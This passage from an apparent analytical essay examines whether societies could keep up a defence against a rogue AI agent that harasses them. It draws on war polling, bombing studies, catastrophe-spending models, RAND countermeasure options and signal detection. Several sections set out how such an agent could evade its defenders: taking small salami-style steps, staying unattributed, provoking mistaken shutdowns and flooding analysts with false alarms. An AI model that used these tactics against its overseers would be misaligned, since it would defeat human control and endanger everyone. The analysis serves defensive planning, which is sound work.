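One reason for the difference is that the same person can sincerely give both answers. Someone may want talks to start tomorrow and still be ready to hold out for years if the terms are bad. In a KIIS survey from the end of 2025, 72 percent would accept a deal that froze the front line and included some compromises (Cyprus Mail, *Vast majority of Ukrainians reject major peace concessions, poll finds*, 2025), and 63 percent were ready to endure the war as long as necessary (Ukrainska Pravda, *Most Ukrainians ready to endure war for as long as needed*, 2025). Those shares add up to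 135 percent, so at least 35 percent of respondents must have held both views.

"Victory" also sets a high bar. Gallup's *Half of Ukrainians Want Quick, Negotiated End to War* (2024) shows that in 2022 and 2023 more than nine in ten of those who wanted to fight on defined it as recovering all the territory lost since 2014, including Crimea. Someone who gives up on Crimea may switch to favoring negotiations while remaining just as willing to resist conquest. Wanting talks also did not mean accepting Russia's demands. In 2024 only 52 percent of those who wanted a quick settlement, or about 27 percent of the whole population, thought Ukraine should be open to giving up some territory.

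People's willingness to make concessions depends heavily on how they would be protected afterwards. In the latest KIIS survey, Grushetskyi read each respondent one of three versions of a deal in which Ukraine hands over the rest of the Donbas region in return for security guarantees. When the guarantees were vague, 61 percent rejected the deal outright. Rejection rose to 75 percent if Ukraine had to withdraw first and could expect only limited American help, and fell to 51 percent if Western troops with a duty to repel a new attack arrived before the handover. Only 320 to 355 people heard each version, so the margin of error is seven points, but this is far smaller than the 24-point gap between the second and third versions.

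Respondents seem to have understood the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. In January, 57 percent were convinced that Russia would use a ceasefire as a pause and attack again, and another 26 percent put the chance at one in two. For many of them, giving up territory without protection would just make the next war harder.

The KIIS question is a better measure of resolve than Gallup's, which partly reflects a change in what people are fighting for. Ukrainians have largely kept their resolve but lowered their aims. That can be sensible in a war between states, since a country can survive without all of its territory. The same adjustment would be more dangerous against a rogue AI agent. Defenders might begin by trying to delete every copy and after some years settle for keeping the agent away from the most important systems, which would give it time to grow even if they were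 as determined as ever to survive.

### Who the polls miss

Pollsters have trouble reaching the people most likely to have given up. In *Polling during war* (2023), Rickard, Toal and colleagues worked with KIIS to try to re-interview 2,212 people they had surveyed in 2019. In October 2022 they interviewed 429 of them. KIIS did not call people who were abroad, under Russian occupation or in areas of active fighting. Dropout was highest in regions such as Luhansk, Donetsk and Kherson, where only 16 percent of respondents had wanted to join NATO in 2019. Wartime polls may therefore overstate unity because they miss people who would have disagreed.

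But the groups missing from polls lean in different directions. Jędrysiak, in *A grim reality and a brighter future*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, notes that polls also leave out soldiers at the front, many of whom strongly oppose concessions. Residents near the front line, whom polls miss too, are probably more tired of the war than other people.

Respondents may also want to sound patriotic. KIIS sometimes tests for this by asking what an acquaintance thinks. When it asked about trust in President Zelensky this way, the figure was 53 percent instead of 61. The same method made no difference to the share willing to trade Donbas territory for guarantees, according to Re: Russia. If people exaggerate their endurance by about as much as their trust in the president, the latest figure of 55 percent would be closer to 47.

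Being willing to endure a war is also a smaller commitment than being willing to fight in it. According to RBC-Ukraine, almost 90 percent of Ukrainians had supported the armed forces in some way over the previous year, and more than half donated regularly. The riot in Lviv was about conscription, and conscripts may be killed. Defence against a rogue agent might need few soldiers, but it would still burden some people more than others, for example if one region's power were cut to protect the whole world.

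The survival claim says that people keep enduring hardship because they can't save themselves by withdrawing. Ukrainians could leave, and millions did. Nobody could emigrate from a conflict in which losing meant human extinction, so a threatened world wouldn't lose people this way. But those who would have left would still vote and answer polls, so that world might look less united than Ukraine does, even if it had more people left to defend it.

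### Bombing meant to break civilian morale

In the Second World War, air forces tried to weaken civilians' resolve by bombing them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry, questioned people in Germany and Japan soon after the fighting ended. Its *Summary Report* on the European war (1945) concluded that bombing had lowered Germans' morale, their belief in victory and their confidence in their leaders, but that they kept working efficiently as long as they had the physical means. The Survey also found that heavier bombing had diminishing returns, since morale in the most heavily bombed cities was not much worse than in moderately damaged ones.

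These findings support the survival claim less than they seem to. The Survey attributed much of the Germans' endurance to the Nazi police state, which made it very dangerous to stop working or to protest. In Japan, 64 percent of people told the Survey that before the surrender they had come to feel personally unable to go on with the war. But a small group of leaders decided when to stop, and the public had little influence on them. In a democracy, that 64 percent could have voted for a government that would make peace. Whether a society endures depends partly on how quickly its leaders have to respond to people who want the war to end.

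Later research mostly agrees that hurting civilians is a poor way to make a government give in. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, examined air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that bombing succeeds when it stops the enemy's armed forces from carrying out their plans, and that punishing the population seldom works when important interests are at stake. Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested this statistically on cases from 1917 to 1999. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

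Bombing did weaken people's effort, however. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2021), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, combined records of raids on more than 900 German towns with records of treason trials. They used variation in the weather to separate the effects of bombing from the Allies' reasons for choosing a target. Towns that suffered more bombing showed more opposition to the regime, and fighter pilots performed worse after raids on their home cities. Germany still fought until Allied armies had overrun it. A small loss of effort is of little use to an attacker trying to force a surrender, but the harassment claim needs only a weakened defence, so a small loss in the right place might be enough.

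Everyone in these cases also knew that they were under attack and who was attacking. Knowing the enemy gives people someone to resist, though it does not guarantee that they are alert, as Israel found in 1973 and 2023. Even then, some people mainly blame their own side. When KIIS asked Ukrainians in December 2025 for the main cause of their power cuts, 54 percent named Russia's open strikes on the electricity system. Re: Russia reports that another 31 percent mainly blamed their own authorities for failing to prepare. If a rogue agent caused the same power cuts and left no clear trace, people would probably blame the authorities much more.

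## What a threat to survival is worth paying to prevent

Polls like the ones in Ukraine gauge how much hardship people are ready to endure in general, but governments have to decide on particular measures, such as a monitoring centre, a software audit or a week without electricity. Each measure requires different sacrifices and affects the chance of survival differently, so the idea that threatened people will accept any sacrifice needs checking one measure at a time.

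### The basic rule

As before, a measure is worth its cost when

cost < Δ*p* × *L*,

where Δ*p*, earlier called *r*, is the fall in the probability of catastrophe and *L* is the loss.

Suppose people value human survival at 1,000 years of economic output, and a measure lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. The measure is worth a thousandth of a year's output, or 0.1 percent. For the whole world, that is a little over $100 billion. This is a lot of money for such a small reduction in risk, but it is also the most the measure is worth, so paying three times as much would be a mistake even with human survival at stake.

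The limit matters because harassment gives defenders many occasions to spend. If an agent causes three incidents a day and each response costs 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, a year of responses costs more than the world produces in that year. Each response passes the test when officials consider it alone, but a thousand of them lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Defenders would do much better to look for a measure that deals with many incidents at once, such as tracing the agent that causes them.

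People's ordinary behaviour fits the rule better than it fits the idea that survival is worth any price. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes how US agencies value safety by asking people what they would pay to lower their risk of death, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The Department of Transportation's 2021 figure, based on such evidence, was $11.8 million per life saved. This means that the average person would pay about $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, not that anyone would accept certain death for $11.8 million.

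Someone facing certain death would presumably give up nearly everything they owned to escape it, and the survival claim is right about that case. But under harassment, each precaution changes the odds of survival only very slightly, and people who badly want to live turn down precautions like that every day.

### Why an infinite loss gives no guidance

A government can use this rule to choose between plans only if *L* is finite. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, as one might argue it should be, Δ*p* × *L* is infinite for every plan that helps at all. A plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping is then worth all the world's wealth, and so is a plan that would almost certainly work.

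Measures could still be ranked by Δ*p* alone, but a country that did this would close its hospitals to raise its chance of survival by one billionth. Many measures could also make things worse. Switching off the power grid, for example, might stop an agent, or it might cripple the people fighting it. If *L* is infinite, the expected value of such a measure is an infinite benefit minus an infinite harm, which is undefined.

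Climate economists have had a similar argument. Martin Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem" holds that some outcomes would be so disastrous that cost-benefit analysis shouldn't apply to them, however unlikely they are. According to the journalist Ronald Bailey, William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had assumed societies so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to prevent such outcomes, which no actual society does.

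Even a very large finite *L* can lead to policies that nobody would accept. Shulman and Thornley consider a government that treats the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It would have reason to build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, and cut Social Security and much medical care to fund all this. They argue that no democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy. Their objection is weaker against the survival claim, which is about people protecting their own lives, so they also work out how much spending those lives alone justify.

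### How much spending the stakes justify

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Starting from Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put an average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They estimate that a package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, with perhaps $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

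They assume that the package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The 0.1-point figure is the weak point, because they have no way to measure it. They defend it as a low bar by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours.

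The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a purely selfish population should spend on the risk from AI alone. In his model people divide their income between consumption and safety. Each extra dollar for safety hurts more than the last, because it comes out of a smaller remaining income, and it also removes less risk. The best level of spending is where the two effects balance, which gives

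*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million, *v* is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

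Jones's full calculation gives a much higher figure. His baseline assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction at the end of a ten-year period. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed.

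| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1 percent | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The period of danger lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

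Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Average spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of all runs and zero in a third of all runs. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

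These figures support part of the survival claim. People who care only about themselves have good reason to spend on a scale that countries normally reach only in wartime or a pandemic. If the danger lasts longer, spending per year is lower, but the total rises from about 1.6 years of GDP over a decade to about 2 years of GDP over two decades.

The cases where optimal spending in the model is zero are more useful to an attacker. With Jones's other baseline values, his equation implies that the best policy is to spend nothing when the risk is below about 0.24 percent. So if years of harmless incidents persuaded people that the risk was 0.2 percent rather than 1 percent, they would rationally stop spending, even though they valued their lives as much as ever. Doubts about whether the spending works would have the same effect.

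Experts' estimates of the risk would have to fall a long way for this to happen. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. When he allowed the risk to be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, the share of model runs with no spending dropped to 12.8 percent. But voters and finance ministers may start from lower estimates. The model also has one decision-maker, one danger and a fixed date when the danger ends, and none of these would apply to defenders facing a patient agent.

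### Why several threats cannot each be judged alone

A society that worries about rogue AI also has to worry about pandemics, nuclear war and floods. The usual approach is to test each precaution separately and adopt all those that pass. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this approach can go wrong when the precautions are expensive.

In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each will halve consumption at some future date. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent either one. They would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, because someone who has already sacrificed 40 percent feels any further sacrifice much more.

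Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent. Each precaution passes the usual test, since it is worth 40 percent. But once people have paid for one, the other is worth only a third of what they have left, which is less than its price, so they do best to prevent only one catastrophe.

Martin and Pindyck apply the theory to seven real dangers, using numbers they call rough. Valued one at a time, preventing the seven is worth a total of about 46 percent of consumption, but preventing all of them together is worth 34 percent. With moderate aversion to risk, the best choice is to prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, the best choice adds a climate catastrophe and drops bioterrorism and storms, although preventing either of those two would still be worth more than it costs.

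Martin and Pindyck point out that small projects can also cause this problem if there are enough of them to affect the whole economy. A long campaign of harassment would lead to that many. Officials could approve each response on sensible grounds and still spend more than the responses were worth together. Money can also move away from countering the agent without anyone becoming careless, because a new pandemic or war raises the price of everything else the government is already paying for.

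Another of their results favours the defenders. People would pay 33 percent to prevent one of the two catastrophes if it were the only one, but 40 percent if the other existed too, because each loss hurts more in a poorer future. By the same logic, harassment that made people poorer should make them willing to give up a larger *share* of what remained to avoid something worse.

The theory also doesn't support leaving extinction as a catastrophe that society chooses not to prevent. It covers disasters that people survive with reduced consumption, and it has to exclude very extreme losses because expected welfare would otherwise have no finite value. A threat to everyone's survival belongs near the top of the list of catastrophes to prevent, provided that officials recognise it when they draw up that list.

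### Who pays when everyone benefits

Some precautions are worth buying only if countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, too little to justify buying it alone, but a coalition that split the bill would gain more than it spent.

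Free riding can stop such a coalition from forming. Suppose four equally large blocs would each gain $646 billion from the measure, which costs $1 trillion. If all four contribute equally, each pays $250 billion and is $396 billion better off. If only three contribute, they still gain, but the fourth keeps the full $646 billion, so each bloc would prefer to be the one that stays out. If three stay out, the last bloc would have to pay the whole $1 trillion for a gain of $646 billion, so it stays out too and everyone loses the protection.

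As the stakes rise, more measures become worthwhile for a single large country to buy alone, and its government has less reason to wait for others. The $400 billion package is worth buying for the United States even if no other country contributes. If the loss from a catastrophe were twice as large, the trillion-dollar measure would also be worth buying for the United States alone.

But a country can't always protect itself by acting alone. Gruetzemacher expects that no single nation could manage a rogue agent with copies in several countries unless it had other governments' cooperation or violated their sovereignty. Some protection then depends on the country that does the least. If nineteen countries search their data centres and the twentieth doesn't, the agent can survive in the twentieth.

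AI developers have a similar problem, because a developer bears the full cost of a delayed product or an extra security team while people outside the company get nearly all of the benefit. Jones concludes that without government intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

### What people pay between disasters

The models calculate how much people should spend, but budgets for other rare dangers are a better guide to how much they actually spend when nothing has happened for a while.

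*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has good reason to wait for a disaster and spend on relief. Preventing a rogue agent's final attack would be even harder to take credit for, since voters would never see the attack. If the attack succeeded, there might be no voters left to reward relief.

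Later research offers more grounds for optimism about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, since people can favour preparedness and still not notice which politicians funded it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports Bechtel and Mannino's finding that opposition to such spending comes from a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of personal experience of disasters. If the same is true of AI, suffering harassment wouldn't be enough to make people support defence, and somebody would have to explain what the defence achieves.

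Households behave much as the harassment claim predicts. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) tracked flood insurance across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its earlier level, although the river was no safer. People in places that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, at a third of the rate. Gallagher found that the pattern fits people who learn sensibly from each flood but then forget, or who never knew about the earlier ones.

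The decline isn't universal. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) examines a large storm that flooded homes both inside the official high-risk zone and just beyond its edge. The rise in insurance was gone after three years inside the zone but was highly persistent outside it, where buying insurance was entirely voluntary. One plausible reason is that people inside already knew they lived in a flood zone, so the storm only reminded them, while people outside discovered that they had been wrong about their risk. The first proven attack by a rogue agent might similarly change spending for a long time, while one more unexplained fault after dozens of others would be at most a reminder.

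Defence budgets have lasted much longer. The United States spent about 14 percent of GDP on defence in 1953, during the Korean War, and about 9 percent in 1960. The share was around 6 percent in the mid-1980s and never went much below 4.5 percent before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Americans paid this for four decades without a Soviet attack on their territory. The share fell by about two-thirds between 1953 and the late 1970s, while the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew enormously. The budget itself shrank far less, because the American economy grew over the same period.

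Counterterrorism spending has lasted too. A study group at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, estimated that the United States spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism from 2002 to 2017, including the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Annual spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008 and was still $175 billion in 2017, sixteen years after the attacks of September 11. The Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created within weeks of those attacks, still screens air passengers in 2026.

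These budgets differ from flood insurance partly because a household has to decide to renew its policy every year, whereas a government department continues unless someone closes it, and its staff, its contractors and the towns that depend on it will resist. The budgets were also meant to counter enemies that could be identified. Intelligence agencies could count Soviet missiles, and terrorist groups often claimed responsibility for attacks. Once the Soviet Union collapsed, American defence spending fell, reaching about 3 percent of GDP by the end of the 1990s.

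Defenders could therefore keep their spending from falling as interest fades by committing it to permanent institutions before the quiet years begin. An agent would want them to treat each incident as a separate accident, like a flood, and never to conclude that they have an enemy. Polls on how highly people prioritize AI risk, covered in a later section, give some indication of how close the public is to that conclusion. A large, stable budget can still go to the wrong things, and most Cold War money bought weapons that would be useless against software.

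### Remedies that do great harm themselves

Some remedies would do harm far beyond their financial cost. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. They are for the worst case, in which an agent has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

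The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how well it would work. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack might hurt people more than it hurt the agent. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

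Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though finance, public safety and the control systems of essential infrastructure all depend on it. Vermeer considers the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, an easier target than the physical connections. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent, and people would then have to find and delete it without the internet.

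The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the agent. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the agent needs. Others would hunt down and delete the agent. Vermeer thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but nobody has built them. A hunter independent enough to win might become a second rogue agent. If its makers limited its independence, it might lose, although it could use whole data centres while the agent had to steal computing power.

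Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable solution, even for authorities willing to accept a great deal of collateral damage. That is a serious problem for the survival claim, because people may be willing to make any sacrifice and still have no tool that works.

Under the Δ*p* × *L* rule, the direct cost of a countermeasure often matters less than whether it raises or lowers the risk of losing, because a large *L* magnifies a change in either direction. Suppose that a global shutdown would destroy half a year of the world's output. With *L* at 1,000 years of output, the shutdown is worth doing if it lowers the risk of losing by more than 0.05 percentage points. But suppose that it sets the agent back enough to lower that risk by two points and weakens the defenders enough to raise it by three. The net increase of one point adds an expected loss of ten years of output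 to the shutdown's direct cost.

Gruetzemacher's rule for drastic measures is more cautious. He proposes that a given class of response is justified only when an incident has done about as much damage as the response would do. An agent that did a few billion dollars of damage a year would therefore stay below the threshold for a regional shutdown indefinitely, even if its chance of eventually winning was rising. Under the Δ*p* × *L* rule, defenders would count that rising chance, if anyone could estimate it.

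Gruetzemacher also doubts that people would pay for complete safety after a crisis. Replacing the network and computing equipment where a contained agent might be hiding would almost certainly remove it, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen unless the damage had already come close to threatening human existence.

Gruetzemacher proposes preparing in advance so that drastic action does less harm. If a country has stored food and medicine and has backup sources of power, its leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they need to. Under the rule, if preparation cut the damage from that global shutdown from half a year of output to a twentieth of a year, a risk reduction of 0.005 points would be enough to justify the shutdown. Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to help deter an agent, because governments would be more willing to carry out a shutdown.

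Gruetzemacher calls resilience more politically tractable than slowing AI development. The disaster research gives some reason to doubt this, because stored food is the sort of preparedness that the voters Healy and Malhotra studied did not reward, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. But a food reserve is also useful in a war, a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack, so people can support it without believing in rogue AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy, without relying on fear of extinction.

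However, if cheaper shutdowns lead leaders to order them on less evidence, leaders will also order more of them by mistake, and an agent could try to provoke them with false signs of an attack.

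## Ambiguous attacks and the cost of false alarms

Leaders who order a shutdown or a smaller response have to act on what they believe is happening, and the truth can stay unclear for a long time. On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for hours because people had seen unidentified objects in its airspace. The police blamed drones flown by "a capable actor" who seemed to be showing off, according to Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* (2025). Within days, other Danish airports and the air force's main fighter base had also stopped flights. After a nine-month investigation, the police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport, as Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) report in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. By then, eight of the country's 12 police districts had reached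 conclusions, and none of the eight could establish that anyone had flown drones illegally (B.T.'s *Medie*, 2026).

The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) summarises a count by the Dutch newspaper Trouw of about 60 reported drone incidents in 11 countries between August and November 2025. Four involved confirmed Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania or Moldova. At least 14 turned out to be hobby drones or other objects such as aircraft, ships and stars, and nobody could verify another 40. Meanwhile, in response to the threat, Belgium installed new detection systems and the Netherlands planned to spend up to €2.5 billion on weapons and detection equipment.

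High stakes influence people only through their estimates of how much an adversary is responsible for. A government that counted the unverified reports as harmless would put Russia's share at about 7 percent, while one that blamed Russia for all of them would put it at about 73 percent.

### Salami tactics

An attacker can keep such estimates low by taking small steps. In *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 book chapter, the economist Thomas Schelling compares this to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. Schelling argues that every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and that this threshold is usually unclear. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An attacker can therefore probe,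 pretend the trespass was an accident if it meets resistance, and go further if it doesn't.

The usual name for this is salami tactics. The name goes back to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of cutting away his rivals like slices of salami. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) defines it as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis*, which are changes that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept them or take on the burden of reversing them. In Maass's model, the victim accepts a change when it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence. Maass cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by *fait accompli* than by threats.

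Maass's model favours salami tactics when retaliating would hurt the victim too, when the victim is unlikely to reverse the change, when each step demands little of the attacker, when the victim doesn't fear further steps, and when the attacker has more to gain later. Many of these conditions would suit a rogue AI agent. Shutting down networks is very expensive, and the defenders might never find every copy the agent had made. But a state can ease its victim's fear of further steps by claiming limited aims, as Hitler did when he justified annexing Austria as national self-determination. Defenders who knew that an AI was pursuing its own goals would probably assume the worst, so the agent has to stop them from finding out.

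Small attacks can also be a sign that the attacker fears a large response. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) examined Russian activity below the threshold of war since the 1990s and found that NATO's threat to escalate seemed to partly restrain it. An agent that only harasses may do so because it expects the defenders to crush an open attack. In that case, the high stakes already protect the defenders as long as the agent believes they would respond in full.

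### When people don't know whom to blame

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), gives some idea of how officials might handle an attack from an unknown source. Participants played members of the US National Security Council after a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles and essential infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, including seven current or former senior officials.

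Before the players knew who was responsible, the response they favoured depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that would ideally include China. Against a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could therefore be worse than not responding, because two of the strongest defenders would be preparing to fight each other while the agent spread.

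The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They were also more inclined to act aggressively, even if that caused serious disruption, when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming. The exercise is weaker evidence about low-level harassment, since 26 deaths in one city would get everyone's attention. After a week, the designers also told the players who the attacker was, whereas Danish police still had no answer after nine months.

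Surveys suggest that doubt about who carried out an attack weakens people's response but doesn't remove it. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) presented 2,025 Americans with hypothetical cyberattacks. People supported retaliation less when the attacker's identity was less certain, but they gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. This might help an unknown agent if people blamed a familiar enemy for its attacks. Support also depends on when people learn who was responsible, according to Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to uncertainty* (2023).

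A later experiment by the same pair found mixed evidence that ambiguity leads to inaction. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave 735 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a scenario in which an attack causes casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and the attack was either armed or cyber. About 41 percent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack, though an armed attack left them less room to escalate. Cadets responded more mildly to attacks that were easier to deny. When the Iranian army was responsible, 27 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 7 percent when Iran's proxies were responsible.

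The cadets always knew that somebody had attacked, so the experiment is weak evidence about how defenders respond to events that may be ordinary faults. Still, frequent mild responses are close to what an attacker needs to exhaust the defenders, since each response uses up some of their resources and few would destroy the attacker.

### When a doubtful sign deserves a response

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, provides a rule for deciding when to respond. Defenders can make two mistakes: a false alarm, or a miss, which means ignoring a hostile event. If correct decisions cost nothing, they should respond when

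P(hostile) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm,

where both probabilities take the evidence into account. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the event were hostile, divided by how probable it would be if the event were harmless. Multiplying the original odds of hostile to harmless by this ratio gives the new odds. The defenders should therefore respond when

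likelihood ratio > (odds of harmless to hostile) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where the odds are those before anyone looked at the evidence.

Suppose one event in 10,000 is hostile and a miss costs a million times as much as a false alarm. (This is the ratio if human survival is worth 1,000 years of economic output and a response costs 0.1 percent of a year's output, as in the earlier example.) The threshold is then 9,999 × 1/1,000,000, or about 0.01.

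With a threshold this low, the defenders should respond even to evidence that favours a harmless explanation. Suppose an ordinary breakdown is 50 times more likely than an attack to produce a certain pattern of faults. When that pattern appears, the chance of an attack is about one in 500,000. But a miss does as much harm as a million false alarms, so the expected harm from ignoring the faults equals that of two false alarms, while responding does at most the harm of one.

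The threshold is much higher when a false alarm does serious harm. The Danish police decided not to shoot at the objects over Copenhagen because the airport was full of passengers and had planes and fuel depots nearby. The Dutch drone expert Wiebe de Jager argues in The Star's *Explainer-Drone incursions* (2025) that the authorities have to be "absolutely sure" that an object is hostile before they intervene. If a false alarm in the example did a thousand times more harm, the threshold would rise to 10, and the defenders should wait for strong evidence.

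### More alarms than anyone can answer

Now suppose there are 1,000 ambiguous events a year and the defenders can respond to only 300. With a threshold of 0.01, nearly all of these events warrant a response, so the defenders have to ignore about 700 of them.

Defenders with less at stake would face fewer false alarms. Suppose that analysts give every event a suspicion score, that the scores of harmless and hostile events follow bell curves of the same width, and that hostile events score one standard deviation higher on average. If a miss were only 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 10, and only about three harmless events a year would reach it. More than 95 percent of hostile events would also fall below it, but defenders who could survive them might accept that. When survival is at stake, the threshold is so low that almost every event reaches it. Existential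 stakes can therefore make defenders easier to exhaust with false alarms.

If the defenders can respond to only 300 events, they do best by choosing the 300 that look most suspicious. How much they stand to lose no longer affects which events they choose. The table shows the chance that they respond to a hostile event, which depends on how good their evidence is and how many events they have to choose from.

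| Events per year | Scores carry no information | Hostile events score one standard deviation higher | Hostile events score two standard deviations higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 15% | 49% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 19% | 55% |

An agent could reduce the defenders' chance of responding to its real attack from 68 to 19 percent by raising the number of events from 1,000 to 10,000, without hiding that attack any better. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) models this kind of flooding, in which false alerts use up human operators' attention. Risk in the model was lowest when operators deliberately ignored some alerts, which supports ranking events over trying to answer them all.

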